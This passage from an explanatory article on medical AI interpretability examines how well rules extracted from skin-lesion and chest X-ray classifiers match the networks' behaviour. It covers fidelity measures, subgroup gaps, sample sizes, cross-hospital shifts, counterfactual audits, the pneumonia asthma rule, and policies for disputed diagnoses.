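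The published figures imply that the first effusion rule set has a fidelity of 98.0% on X-rays with effusion and 98.5% on healthy ones. For the edited rules, the figures only narrow fidelity to between 95% and 98% on X-rays with effusion and between 96% and 99% on healthy ones. Ngan and colleagues could have reported the exact values from data they already had.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two classifiers that seldom diagnose cancer will agree on most images even if neither has anything to do with the other. *Cohen's kappa*, the scale on which the skin rules scored 0.84 against the checklist, corrects for this:

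κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two unrelated classifiers would reach if they gave each diagnosis as often as these two do. In the skin example, the network calls 29.2% of the images melanoma and the rules 28.0%, so the expected agreement is

0.292 × 0.280 + 0.708 × 0.720 = 0.592,

and κ is (0.916 − 0.592) / (1 − 0.592) = 0.79. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give this number a concrete meaning. If one classifier copies another's answer with some probability and otherwise guesses, with both giving each answer equally often, κ equals the probability of copying. The rules thus behave roughly as if they copied the network on 79% of images and guessed on the rest.

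For the same fidelity, κ is lower when a disease is rare. At 98% fidelity, κ is 0.96 if both models call half of the images cancer and 0.79 if both call 5% cancer. κ can also become unstable when nearly all answers fall into one category. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a κ of −0.11 for ratings of legal texts, although the raters gave the same score in 78.6% of cases. For rare diseases, κ is therefore best read alongside the fidelity for each diagnosis.

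Shared accuracy can also inflate fidelity, because two accurate classifiers often agree by both being right, whatever their reasons. Klein and colleagues use *error consistency*, which applies the formula for κ to whether each classifier is right or wrong instead of to its diagnosis. Two unrelated classifiers with the accuracies of the effusion network and its first rule set would agree on 91.2% of X-rays. Measured from that baseline, the observed 98.2% gives an error consistency of about 0.80. The edited rules have only slightly lower fidelity, at 97.0%, but their error consistency is about 0.65, so they are noticeably worse at predicting the network's errors, at least on these images.

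The difference between 0.80 and 0.65 may still be partly noise, because it depends on a handful of X-rays. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new sets of the same size from the test images, allowing repeats within each set, and recomputing the measure on each one. In their simulations, the interval containing 95% of the results was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, and wider for classifiers that were almost always right.

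### Fidelity for each rule

A doctor looking at one image usually sees only the rule that applies to it, so the fidelity of that rule matters more than the average. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, measure fidelity only on the cases that a rule covers, and their software lets users set the desired fidelity, coverage and length. For the skin example, this gives:

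| Condition | Images covered | Network gives the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Veil | 210 | 89.5% |
| Atypical network and streaks | 110 | 87.3% |
| Neither (default: not melanoma) | 720 | 93.3% |

The first two rows overlap because 40 images have all three findings. Fidelity can also vary within a rule. The veil rule matches the network on all 40 of those images, but on only 75% of the 60 with a veil alone. The rules also depart from the seven-point checklist on the veil-only images, so the veil rule describes the network least reliably on the lesions where the comparison with clinical criteria matters most.

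Some rule sets give no answer or conflicting answers for some images, so researchers have to decide how to count them. Suppose a rule set covers 900 of 1,000 images and matches the network on 882. Its fidelity is 98% on the images it covers and 88.2% on all of them. Bonasera and Carrizosa assign uncovered cases to the most common class, and when several rules apply, they use the one that covers the most training cases. They also mention letting the original model answer instead. That is sensible in use, but counting those answers as agreement would inflate fidelity because it compares the model with itself.

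### Fidelity for each group of patients

Fidelity can differ between patients of different ages, sexes or skin tones. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two measures of this. The maximum fidelity gap is the largest difference between one group's fidelity and the average, and the mean fidelity gap is the average difference between groups. Suppose that a skin classifier's rules have these fidelities:

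| Skin tone | Images | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 800 | 97% |
| Medium | 150 | 94% |
| Dark | 50 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 95.7% |

Overall fidelity is 95.7%, but for patients with dark skin the rules misdescribe the network in one case out of five. This gap of 15.7 percentage points is the largest between any group and the overall figure. The mean gap between pairs of groups is 11.3 points.

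Uneven fidelity can also distort a check for bias. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proves this for the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups in how often a model gives the positive answer. The surrogate's gap minus the original model's gap equals the difference between the groups in the surrogate's average error, where error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. For example, if a network flags 30% of light-skinned and 20% of dark-skinned patients, and the rules flag 30% and 28%, the network has a gap of ten percentage points but the rules have a gap of two. An auditor who read only the rules would greatly underestimate the network's disparity.

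Bach and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on three datasets. They found that some, including two popular ones that score the importance of each input, were more likely than others to produce differences in explanation quality between groups. Those methods do not extract rules, but a rule learner can also neglect small groups, because a condition that matters for only 50 of 1,000 images adds little to overall fidelity. Ngan and colleagues report one fidelity figure for each effusion rule set, with no breakdown by patient group.

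### How many images a fidelity figure needs

Perfect agreement on a small test set does not rule out disagreement on new images. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 80 independent images is (1 − p)⁸⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 3.7%. A rule set that matches the network on all 80 validation X-rays could therefore disagree with it on nearly 4% of new ones. For the 40 X-rays with effusion, the limit is about 7%.

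If the rules match the classifier on every test image, the upper 95% confidence limit on their disagreement rate is about 3 divided by the number of images. Showing that disagreement is below 1% therefore takes about 300 images without a mismatch. Showing the same for a cancer that appears in 5% of images would take about 300 images of that cancer, or about 6,000 images from ordinary practice. Several images of the same patient provide less evidence than the same number of images from different patients.

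The first effusion rule set had seven mismatches in 400 images, which is compatible with a true mismatch rate between about 0.7% and 3.6%. This range would be valid only for images that were not used to fit the rules.

Unlike accuracy, fidelity can be measured without reference diagnoses. Researchers can run the network and the rules on thousands of unlabelled images and count how often their outputs match, so they have little reason to rely on 80 images. They need diagnoses only to find out whether the network or the rules were right, or to calculate fidelity separately for patients with and without the disease.

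### Same answers, different reasons

Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish *external fidelity*, which is agreement in two models' outputs, from *internal fidelity*, which is agreement in how the models reach them. Nearly all the fidelity figures for rule sets measure external fidelity. A general way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the concepts by their importance to each model and compare the rankings. *Kendall's τ* compares them by counting the pairs of concepts that both models put in the same order, subtracting the pairs they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. If the network ranks veil first, atypical network second and streaks third, and the rules swap the last two, τ is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The result depends on a trustworthy measure of each concept's importance to the network, which is difficult to obtain when concepts occur together.

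Even a fidelity of 100% is compatible with completely different reasons. Suppose that in one hospital's photographs, a ruler lies beside every lesion with a veil and beside no other lesion. If the network responds only to the ruler, the rule "if veil, then melanoma" reproduces all its answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that such explanations exist. Their theorem also gives a limit on how much fidelity one has to give up to hide a suspect feature. There is always an explanation without the feature that disagrees with the original model on no more than

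d + 2e + a

of cases. Here *d* is the disagreement of the best explanation of any kind, *e* is the disagreement between the original model and the best model that lacks the suspect feature, and *a* is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that second model must also look acceptable. If these are 2%, 1% and 1%, an explanation that never mentions the ruler can reach at least 95% fidelity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately searched for misleading explanations. They built a classifier for bail decisions that openly used race and gender, then generated rules that imitated its decisions without using either. The search excluded prohibited features and favored ones that people expect to see. Legal experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules as when they saw the classifier itself.

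The clinician's edit in the effusion study was meant to make the rules clinically relevant, but it followed the same pattern. The clinician removed conditions that looked irrelevant and added expected ones, and fidelity stayed at 97.0%. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that people cannot reliably tell whether an odd explanation comes from a faulty method or a flawed model. Removing a condition because it looks irrelevant assumes that the method was at fault.

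In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared how closely models agree on answers with how closely they agree on reasons. They studied language models rather than medical image classifiers, and their surrogates were other language models not trained to imitate the target. For 11 models answering yes-or-no questions about a text, they compared how strongly each model favoured "yes", then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each deletion changed the models' answers. The table gives the median r² between pairs of models, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the two models' values.

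| Questions compared | Answers | Effect of deleting a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |

Over all questions, the models agreed much more on the answers than on which sentences mattered. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on which ones mattered fell to 0.168. But most of the sentence-level gap disappeared once the correct answer was held fixed, and it reversed among questions that both models answered correctly. Much of the agreement on answers therefore came from both models being right. The high fidelity of the effusion rules probably has a similar source, which is why their agreement with the network on cases it gets wrong is more informative.

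A test of reasons has to change something and see whether the surrogate still fits. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models for tables of data, sets four conditions for a faithful surrogate:

- its scores correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more;
- its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's;
- κ is at least 0.8;
- it still matches the model after researchers disable everything in the model except the parts that the surrogate names.

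The skin rules, with a κ of 0.79, would narrowly fail the third condition. Only the fourth concerns reasons. Testing it on the effusion rules would mean muting every filter that the rules do not mention and measuring fidelity again. The nearest result from Ngan and colleagues is that the network was 92.0% accurate with only the filters for the four regions in the edited rules left on. They kept all the filters for those regions, not just the four that the rules use, and did not report how often the muted network matched the rules. Given the accuracies of the muted network and the rules, the agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to 97%.

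A surrogate can also have high fidelity and still miss what makes the network good. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this on regression, the prediction of a number, using insurance costs and measuring fit by R², where 1 is perfect. A neural network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear model trained on the same data reached 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network fitted the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but the actual costs with only 0.67. The surrogate's R² on actual costs could fall 0.20 below the network's because R² compares squared errors, so the accuracy limit for two diagnoses does not apply.

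The result still needs replication. If both linear models were least-squares fits evaluated on the same data, the surrogate could score 0.11 below the directly trained model only if more than four-fifths of the network's squared error were linear, and training normally removes most linear error.

### Images from another hospital

Fidelity is measured on a particular set of images, so it can change at another hospital with a different mix of patients, even if the network treats each combination of concepts the same way. If lesions with only a veil made up 20% of the skin images instead of 6%, and the other combinations kept their relative proportions, the fidelity of the rules would fall from 91.6% to 89.1%.

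Fidelity can fall much further on a new collection of images if two features that occurred together in the first no longer do. At a hospital that never puts rulers beside lesions, the ruler-based network would call every lesion harmless, while the veil rule would still flag those with a veil. If 21% of the lesions had a veil, fidelity would drop from 100% to 79%. ERIC's thresholds are averages over the training images, so a different X-ray machine could also move many images across those thresholds, and so change their symbols, even if the patients were no different.

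None of the medical rule-extraction studies described above reports fidelity at a second hospital. The closest evidence concerns saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measures how strongly the maps concentrate on the chest. For one common network design, the maps were less concentrated for five of six findings in one outside collection and for four of ten in another. For a second design, the shifts went in both directions. Averaged over all findings, the first design showed no shift, because the collections contained different mixes of findings. Averaging the fidelity of rules over findings could hide changes in the same way. The study also concludes that a shift alone does not show whether a network's decisions have become less reliable.

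Fidelity can stay high while the network gets worse. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) reports that the networks' AUC, a measure of how well they separate diagnoses, fell by 7% on average at a hospital held out from training. Rules that still matched such a network would repeat its new errors. If they matched it on 98% of cases, their accuracy would be within two percentage points of the network's, however low that was.

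Eshbaugh's second experiment shows both patterns, again in regression. Eshbaugh trained the network and its linear surrogate on house prices in middle-income areas, then tested them on the areas with the lowest and highest incomes. In the table, lower errors are better.

| Test areas | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
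| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the richest areas, the network's error nearly doubled while fidelity stayed the same. In the poorest areas, fidelity fell sharply although the network did almost as well as before. Part of that drop may come from using R², which measures the mismatch relative to the spread of the network's outputs. That spread is probably smaller within a group of similar areas.

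If fidelity has fallen at a new hospital, researchers can extract new rules from the network's predictions on that hospital's images. They need reference diagnoses to find out whether the network itself is still accurate there.

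## Finding the cause when rules, network and criteria disagree

An extracted rule may contradict a clinical guideline that the network follows, either because the rule describes the network badly or because the software misread the images. If neither is the case, the network may have learned something wrong, or the guideline may be incomplete. Each problem needs a different remedy, so researchers need tests to distinguish them.

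### Five causes and their tests

In the example with 1,000 skin images, the extracted rules classify a lesion with only a blue-white veil as melanoma, and the shortened seven-point checklist does not. There are five likely causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread a concept | Dermatologists mark the findings again without seeing the network's diagnosis | Many "veil only" lesions have another finding, or no veil |
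| A threshold is badly placed | Extract the rules again with slightly different thresholds | The disputed rule disappears |
| The rules describe the network badly | Compare the network's own diagnoses with the criteria on the disputed images | The network follows the criteria there |
| The network departs from the criteria | Add or remove the finding in an image and leave the rest unchanged | The network's diagnosis changes as the rule predicts |
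| The criteria are incomplete | Compare the criteria with biopsy results on the disputed images | Many lesions that the criteria clear are melanomas |

Misread concepts and bad thresholds both put wrong symbols in the table, but the concept scores help to tell them apart. If the veil-only lesions mostly have streak scores just below the threshold of 0.5, the threshold is the more likely cause. If dermatologists see clear streaks in lesions that score 0.05, the predictor has failed to recognise the streaks.

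The dermatologists should also mark a random sample of undisputed images. If they correct only the disputed ones, the number of disputes can only fall, even if the new marks are no better than the old.

Several causes can be present at once, and the last two often occur together. A network can disagree with the criteria because it has learned something true that they leave out. The biopsy results then show whether the network is wrong, but not what in the image caused the disagreement.

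### How far the network departs from the criteria

The quickest test compares the network with the criteria directly, using only the network's diagnoses and the concept marks, which researchers already have. Some papers report only how often the rules disagree with the network and with the criteria, but those two rates still limit how often the network and the criteria can disagree with each other.

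With two possible diagnoses, the network, the rules and the criteria either all agree on an image or one of them differs from the other two. Let *x* be the share of images on which only the network differs, *y* the share on which only the rules differ, and *z* the share on which only the criteria differ. Then

disagreement between rules and network = x + y,

disagreement between rules and criteria = y + z,

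disagreement between network and criteria = x + z.

The network disagrees with the criteria at a rate of x + z. This rate is at most the sum of the other two, x + 2y + z, and at least the difference between them, which is the difference between x and z. The same limits hold with more than two diagnoses, because the rules cannot match both the network and the criteria on an image where those two differ.

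In the skin example, the rules disagree with the network on 8.4% of images and with the checklist on 6.0%, so the network must disagree with the checklist on between 2.4% and 14.4%. A direct count gives 114 images, or 11.4%. Solving the equations for *x*, *y* and *z* then shows which answer stands alone on each disputed image:

| Answer that differs from the other two | Images | Which images |
|---|---|---|
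| Network | 69 | scattered over six other combinations of findings |
| Rules | 15 | veil only, network says "not melanoma" |
| Checklist | 45 | veil only, network says "melanoma" |

Comparing the rules with the checklist reveals only 45 of the network's 114 departures from the checklist. It misses the other 69 because the rules and the checklist agree there. These 69 include 21 lesions with at least two findings, which the checklist flags but the network calls harmless. The rules flag all 220 lesions that the checklist flags, so a reader who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the network is at least as cautious as the checklist.

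The limits are narrow when either rate is small. If rules with 98% fidelity disagree with the criteria on 28% of images, the network disagrees with the criteria on 26% to 30%. If the extracted rules are identical to the criteria, the network disagrees with the criteria at a rate of exactly 1 − fidelity. For example, a classifier whose rules match the guideline and have 90% fidelity departs from the guideline on one image in ten.

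### Lesions with only a veil

The largest group of departures is the 45 veil-only lesions, out of 60, that the network calls melanoma. Suppose that dermatologists examine all 60 for the seven findings on the full checklist, without knowing the network's diagnoses, and find the following (the numbers are again invented):

| Findings according to the dermatologists | Images | Network: melanoma | Network: not |
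|---|---|---|---|
| Veil, and atypical network or streaks | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Veil, and only findings left out of the short checklist | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Veil only | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| None of the seven | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 15 |

A veil with any other finding scores at least 3 on the full checklist, so the full checklist and the network agree on 29 of the 45 lesions. In 17 of these, the concept predictor had missed an atypical pigment network or streaks. In the other 12, the short checklist caused the disagreement because it leaves out findings such as irregular vessels. The remaining 16 lesions are still departures. The new marks also show three departures in the other direction, where the full checklist indicates melanoma and the network does not.

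If biopsies find melanoma in 11 of the 14 lesions that have only a veil, the network has probably learned something that the checklist misses. If they find it in only two, the network raises too many false alarms. Doctors usually biopsy only lesions that worry them, so many veil-only lesions may have no reference diagnosis, and those that do are likely to be the more suspicious ones.

Biopsies would not show what the network responds to. It calls 14 of the 22 veil-only lesions melanoma but not the other eight, so something besides the veil's presence matters. It could be how dense the veil is, or a ruler at the edge of the photograph. To find out, researchers have to change the image or the network.

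### Altered images and the dermatology audit

A *counterfactual image* is a version of a real image altered so that a classifier gives a different diagnosis. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used such images to audit five skin-cancer classifiers without extracting any rules. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and two, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research. The team built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, to resemble the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

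For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one image generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary photographs. From a real image, a generator produces two similar versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The researchers trained the generators to change only features that push the classifier's output in the intended direction. They discarded pairs that did not produce the two diagnoses or that contained visible artefacts.

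Two dermatologists then compared the pairs independently, without knowing which version the classifier had classified as malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded any differences they saw, so the audit could find influences that a fixed list of concepts would leave out.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. In dermoscopic images, three classifiers also relied partly on an atypical pigment network, and SIIM-ISIC most clearly used a blue-white veil. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including brown spots, hair and a pink tint. Brown spots counted towards melanoma for some classifiers and against it for others.

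Three misdiagnoses from the audit had different causes. Scanoma classified a benign lesion as melanoma partly because of its atypical pigment network, a clinical finding that doctors use in the same way, and dermatologists on the team said they would have had the lesion biopsied too. In another false alarm, Scanoma was influenced by a feature outside the lesion, the lack of grooves in the surrounding skin. ModelDerm missed a malignant lesion partly because it treated dark pigment as a benign sign, the opposite of its clinical meaning.

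This method is limited for checking rules because the two versions of a lesion can differ in several ways at once. DeGrave and colleagues note that existing techniques could not reliably add or remove an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. They could change colour on its own, so they shifted the tint of 20,260 dermoscopic images. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, which confirmed what the pairs had suggested.

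The audit identifies influential features and their usual direction, but not how they combine. It could not distinguish the extracted rule, "veil, or atypical network and streaks", from the checklist's "at least two of the three", because every finding counts towards melanoma in both. Distinguishing them would require an image editor that changes one finding at a time. If researchers added a veil to lesions with no findings, a network that follows the extracted rule would change its answer to melanoma, and one that follows the checklist would not. If they removed the veil from the 14 veil-only lesions and the network still classified them as melanoma, it would be responding to something other than the veil.

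Newer generators are diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies one to slides of cancer tissue. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, experts could not tell generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they recognised generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. If editing leaves traces, a classifier may respond to the traces instead of the finding. A useful control is to edit an irrelevant part of the same image and check whether the diagnosis stays the same.

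### Muting units and choosing new images

Muting filters, as in the pleural effusion study, tests the network directly, without a surrogate. Ngan and colleagues measured how muting affected accuracy, which indicates whether a group of filters matters for the task as a whole. To explain a mismatch, researchers would mute the filters behind the disputed condition and count how many diagnoses change on the disputed images, then repeat the test with the same number of other filters for comparison.

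For example, if muting the two collarbone filters in the first effusion rules changed almost no diagnoses, the tree learner probably selected them only because they correlated with the network's diagnoses. If muting them changed many diagnoses, mainly for patients who were lying down, the network would appear to use the patient's position as a shortcut.

Researchers can also look for new images on which competing explanations predict different answers. To find out whether a network responds to veils or to rulers, they need images of lesions with a veil and no ruler, or the reverse. They can search a large unlabelled collection for candidates, so experts only have to examine the selected images.

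Images on which any two of the three answers differ are useful for finding causes. In the skin example, there are 129 of these. Selecting only the 84 on which the rules and the network disagree would leave out the 45 on which both depart from the checklist. Because the 129 images were selected for disagreement, the share of errors among them does not indicate the share in ordinary practice.

### The asthma rule

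The best-known suspicious rule in medical machine learning came from a model trained directly on patient data, not from a surrogate. In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia.

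The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Using this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied them the treatment that made them low-risk. The project rejected its neural networks as too risky and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each finding. On one dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural networks.

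The rule learner that produced the asthma rule was trained on patient records, not on the neural network's outputs, although people often retell the story as one about a network that learned a dangerous rule. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) compared eight models, including a neural network and a rule learner, all trained on the same 9,847 cases. However, there is no fidelity figure for how closely the asthma rule matches the network's outputs.

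Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had learned the same pattern. They write that if the rule learner had found it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Later versions of the claim are more cautious. Caruana is "pretty sure" in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), and slides from Caruana (2017) use the word "probably".

The inference is well supported because other models found the same pattern. Logistic regression gave asthma a weight that lowered the predicted risk. Twenty years later, a GA2M, a model that adds up a separate curve for each finding and for selected pairs of findings, also associated asthma with lower risk. A direct test would still have been better, and it is simple when the inputs are tables of findings. Researchers could change only the asthma entry to "no" in the records of patients with asthma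 and run the network again. If the predicted risk rose, the network had treated asthma as protective.

The GA2M also linked chest pain and heart disease to a lower risk of death, probably for similar reasons. The rule learner missed these links, but Caruana believes the original network had learned them. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could have corrected the asthma problem, but rejected the networks mainly because they could not tell what else might need correcting.

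None of the five causes quite fits this case. The rule was true of the data, but the data showed how patients fared under existing care, and the doctors wanted to know who could safely be treated at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had described this danger in general terms in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Their database contained only hospital patients, so using a model trained on it to decide who could go home meant assuming that low-risk patients would do no worse there. Caruana notes that an insurer who wanted to predict deaths under existing care could use the asthma pattern without correcting it.

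### The dispute over surrogates

Some researchers think hospitals should not use surrogates at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice and that people should use interpretable models instead. Rudin describes an explanation, in the usual sense, as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what the opaque one does. A doctor cannot trust an explanation for an individual patient if it matches the network on only nine patients in ten, and an explanation that matched on every patient would make the network unnecessary.

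This objection is weaker for the diagnosis than for the reasons behind it. A doctor can run both the network and the rules on a patient's image and see whether they agree, and so can find the 84 disagreements in the skin example. But when they agree, as on the other 916 images, the doctor cannot tell whether the network reached its answer in the way the rule describes.

Someone can also choose a surrogate in order to mislead. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, rules that left out race and gender made a classifier that used both look trustworthy. A milder deception is possible in the skin example, where a company could reassure a hospital by presenting the checklist itself as the network's rule set. Fidelity would fall by only three points, which most buyers would hardly notice.

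Measuring fidelity separately for each combination of findings would reveal this choice, because the checklist matches the network on only 15 of the 60 veil-only lesions. It would not reveal that a network relies on rulers if "ruler" is not on the list of concepts. An outside auditor therefore needs access to the network and must be free to add concepts, as the dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' audit were.

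Rudin's alternative can also be disputed. In a talk, Rudin (2020) said that interpretable models do not seem to lose accuracy in high-stakes decisions and that their explanations are faithful to what they compute. The pneumonia data support the claim about accuracy for tables of findings. The interpretable GA2M had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. There is less evidence for medical images, where even a network with a rule layer needs an opaque part to detect the concepts.

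*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. It also cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* notes that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and argues that even models called interpretable need explaining. For instance, the decision tree from the skin example includes "no veil" in its path for a lesion with an atypical network and streaks, although a veil would not change the diagnosis.

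People who use rules for auditing answer Rudin differently, by saying that they do not need a rule to be right about every patient. Bonasera and Carrizosa cite earlier work that separates two uses of rule extraction: understanding an opaque model's predictions, and obtaining a readable model to use in its place. An auditor wants the first and can treat a rule as a lead to investigate. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the auditor has run one unnecessary test. The COVID-19 rule that led researchers to a filter for overall greyness was useful in this way, whatever its exact fidelity. Ngan and colleagues likewise propose having experts examine the rules behind false predictions more closely.

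This defence seems right for finding faults, but not for ruling them out. The skin rules revealed only 45 of the network's 114 departures from the checklist. An auditor who finds no faults in a set of rules therefore has little reason to conclude that the network has none.

### Three policies for a disputed patient

When the network and the rules give a patient different diagnoses, a hospital can follow the network, follow the rules or refer the patient to a clinician. Always following the rules in these cases is the same as replacing the network with the rules, because the two agree on every other patient. This is a good idea only if the rules are the better classifier.

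Suppose biopsies later give the true diagnosis for the 84 lesions in the skin example on which the network and the rules disagreed. They show melanoma in 30 of the 48 lesions that only the network classified as melanoma, and in nine of the 36 that only the rules did. Suppose also that a clinician who examined all 84 would have correctly identified 33 of the 39 melanomas and 36 of the 45 benign lesions.

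| Policy | Correct | Missed melanomas | False alarms | Lesions to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the network | 57 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Follow the rules | 27 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Refer to a clinician | 69 | 6 | 9 | 84 |

Accuracy is a poor basis for the choice because the two kinds of error are not equally serious. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore weighted them differently. The worse error in their study was to call a patient low-risk who then died. Their clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients the model called low-risk. The rule set that achieved this weighted such an error 30 times as heavily as the opposite one. It was only 44.6% accurate, compared with 89.9% for a rule set that weighted the errors equally.

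If a missed melanoma counts as ten false alarms, the errors under the three policies in the table are equivalent to 108, 327 and 69 false alarms, not counting the clinician's time. Treating every disputed lesion as melanoma would miss none and cause 45 false alarms. With these numbers, removing all the disputed lesions would be better than asking the clinician.

Referral also brings up only cases where the rules and the network differ, so the clinician never sees the errors they share. In the effusion study, the first rule set repeated all 15 of the network's errors on the 400 training X-rays, so reviewing its seven disagreements with the network could not have corrected any of those errors. The edited rules disagreed with the network on 12 X-rays, including three of its errors. That is much better than chance, since 12 X-rays picked at random would contain about half an error on average,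 but the other 12 errors would not have been referred. A more faithful surrogate is therefore often less useful for choosing which patients to refer.

Referral also takes time. In a survey that Ngan and colleagues cite, 82% of radiologists who used AI to help interpret images considered its results reliable, but only 25% reported a lighter workload. If a hospital refers disputed cases to a clinician, the clinician should record the findings before seeing either diagnosis. Otherwise, the clinician may choose the more convincing explanation.

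### Editing the rules does not edit the network

If a clinician deletes a bad rule from a surrogate, the network doesn't change. In the skin example, if someone replaced the extracted rules with the checklist, the new rules would classify all 60 veil-only lesions as harmless, but the network would still classify 45 of them as melanoma. The surrogate would then describe the network less accurately than before.

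The effusion study can easily give the impression that editing the rules changes the network itself. Ngan and colleagues describe their method as a way for clinicians to "intervene in the decisions of a CNN" (a convolutional neural network). In practice, the clinician's changes produced what the paper also calls an alternative model, a decision tree that uses a different choice of filters. A doctor who read only the edited rules would be less likely to suspect that the collarbone filters might still influence the original network's diagnoses.

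To put the edited rules into effect, a hospital can validate them and use them in place of the network, though in this case it would still need the network's filters to compute the symbols. Researchers can also retrain the network on corrected data or on the edited rules, then extract its rules again to see what it learned.

When a model computes its predictions directly from readable parts, editing those parts changes the predictions. In the pneumonia project, researchers could correct the logistic regression by changing the weight for asthma from negative to positive or zero, and every later prediction would use the new weight. In a GA2M, an expert can redraw the curve for a finding to the same effect. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data and retraining. The new model could learn the same pattern from related variables, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it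 would be harder to notice and correct.
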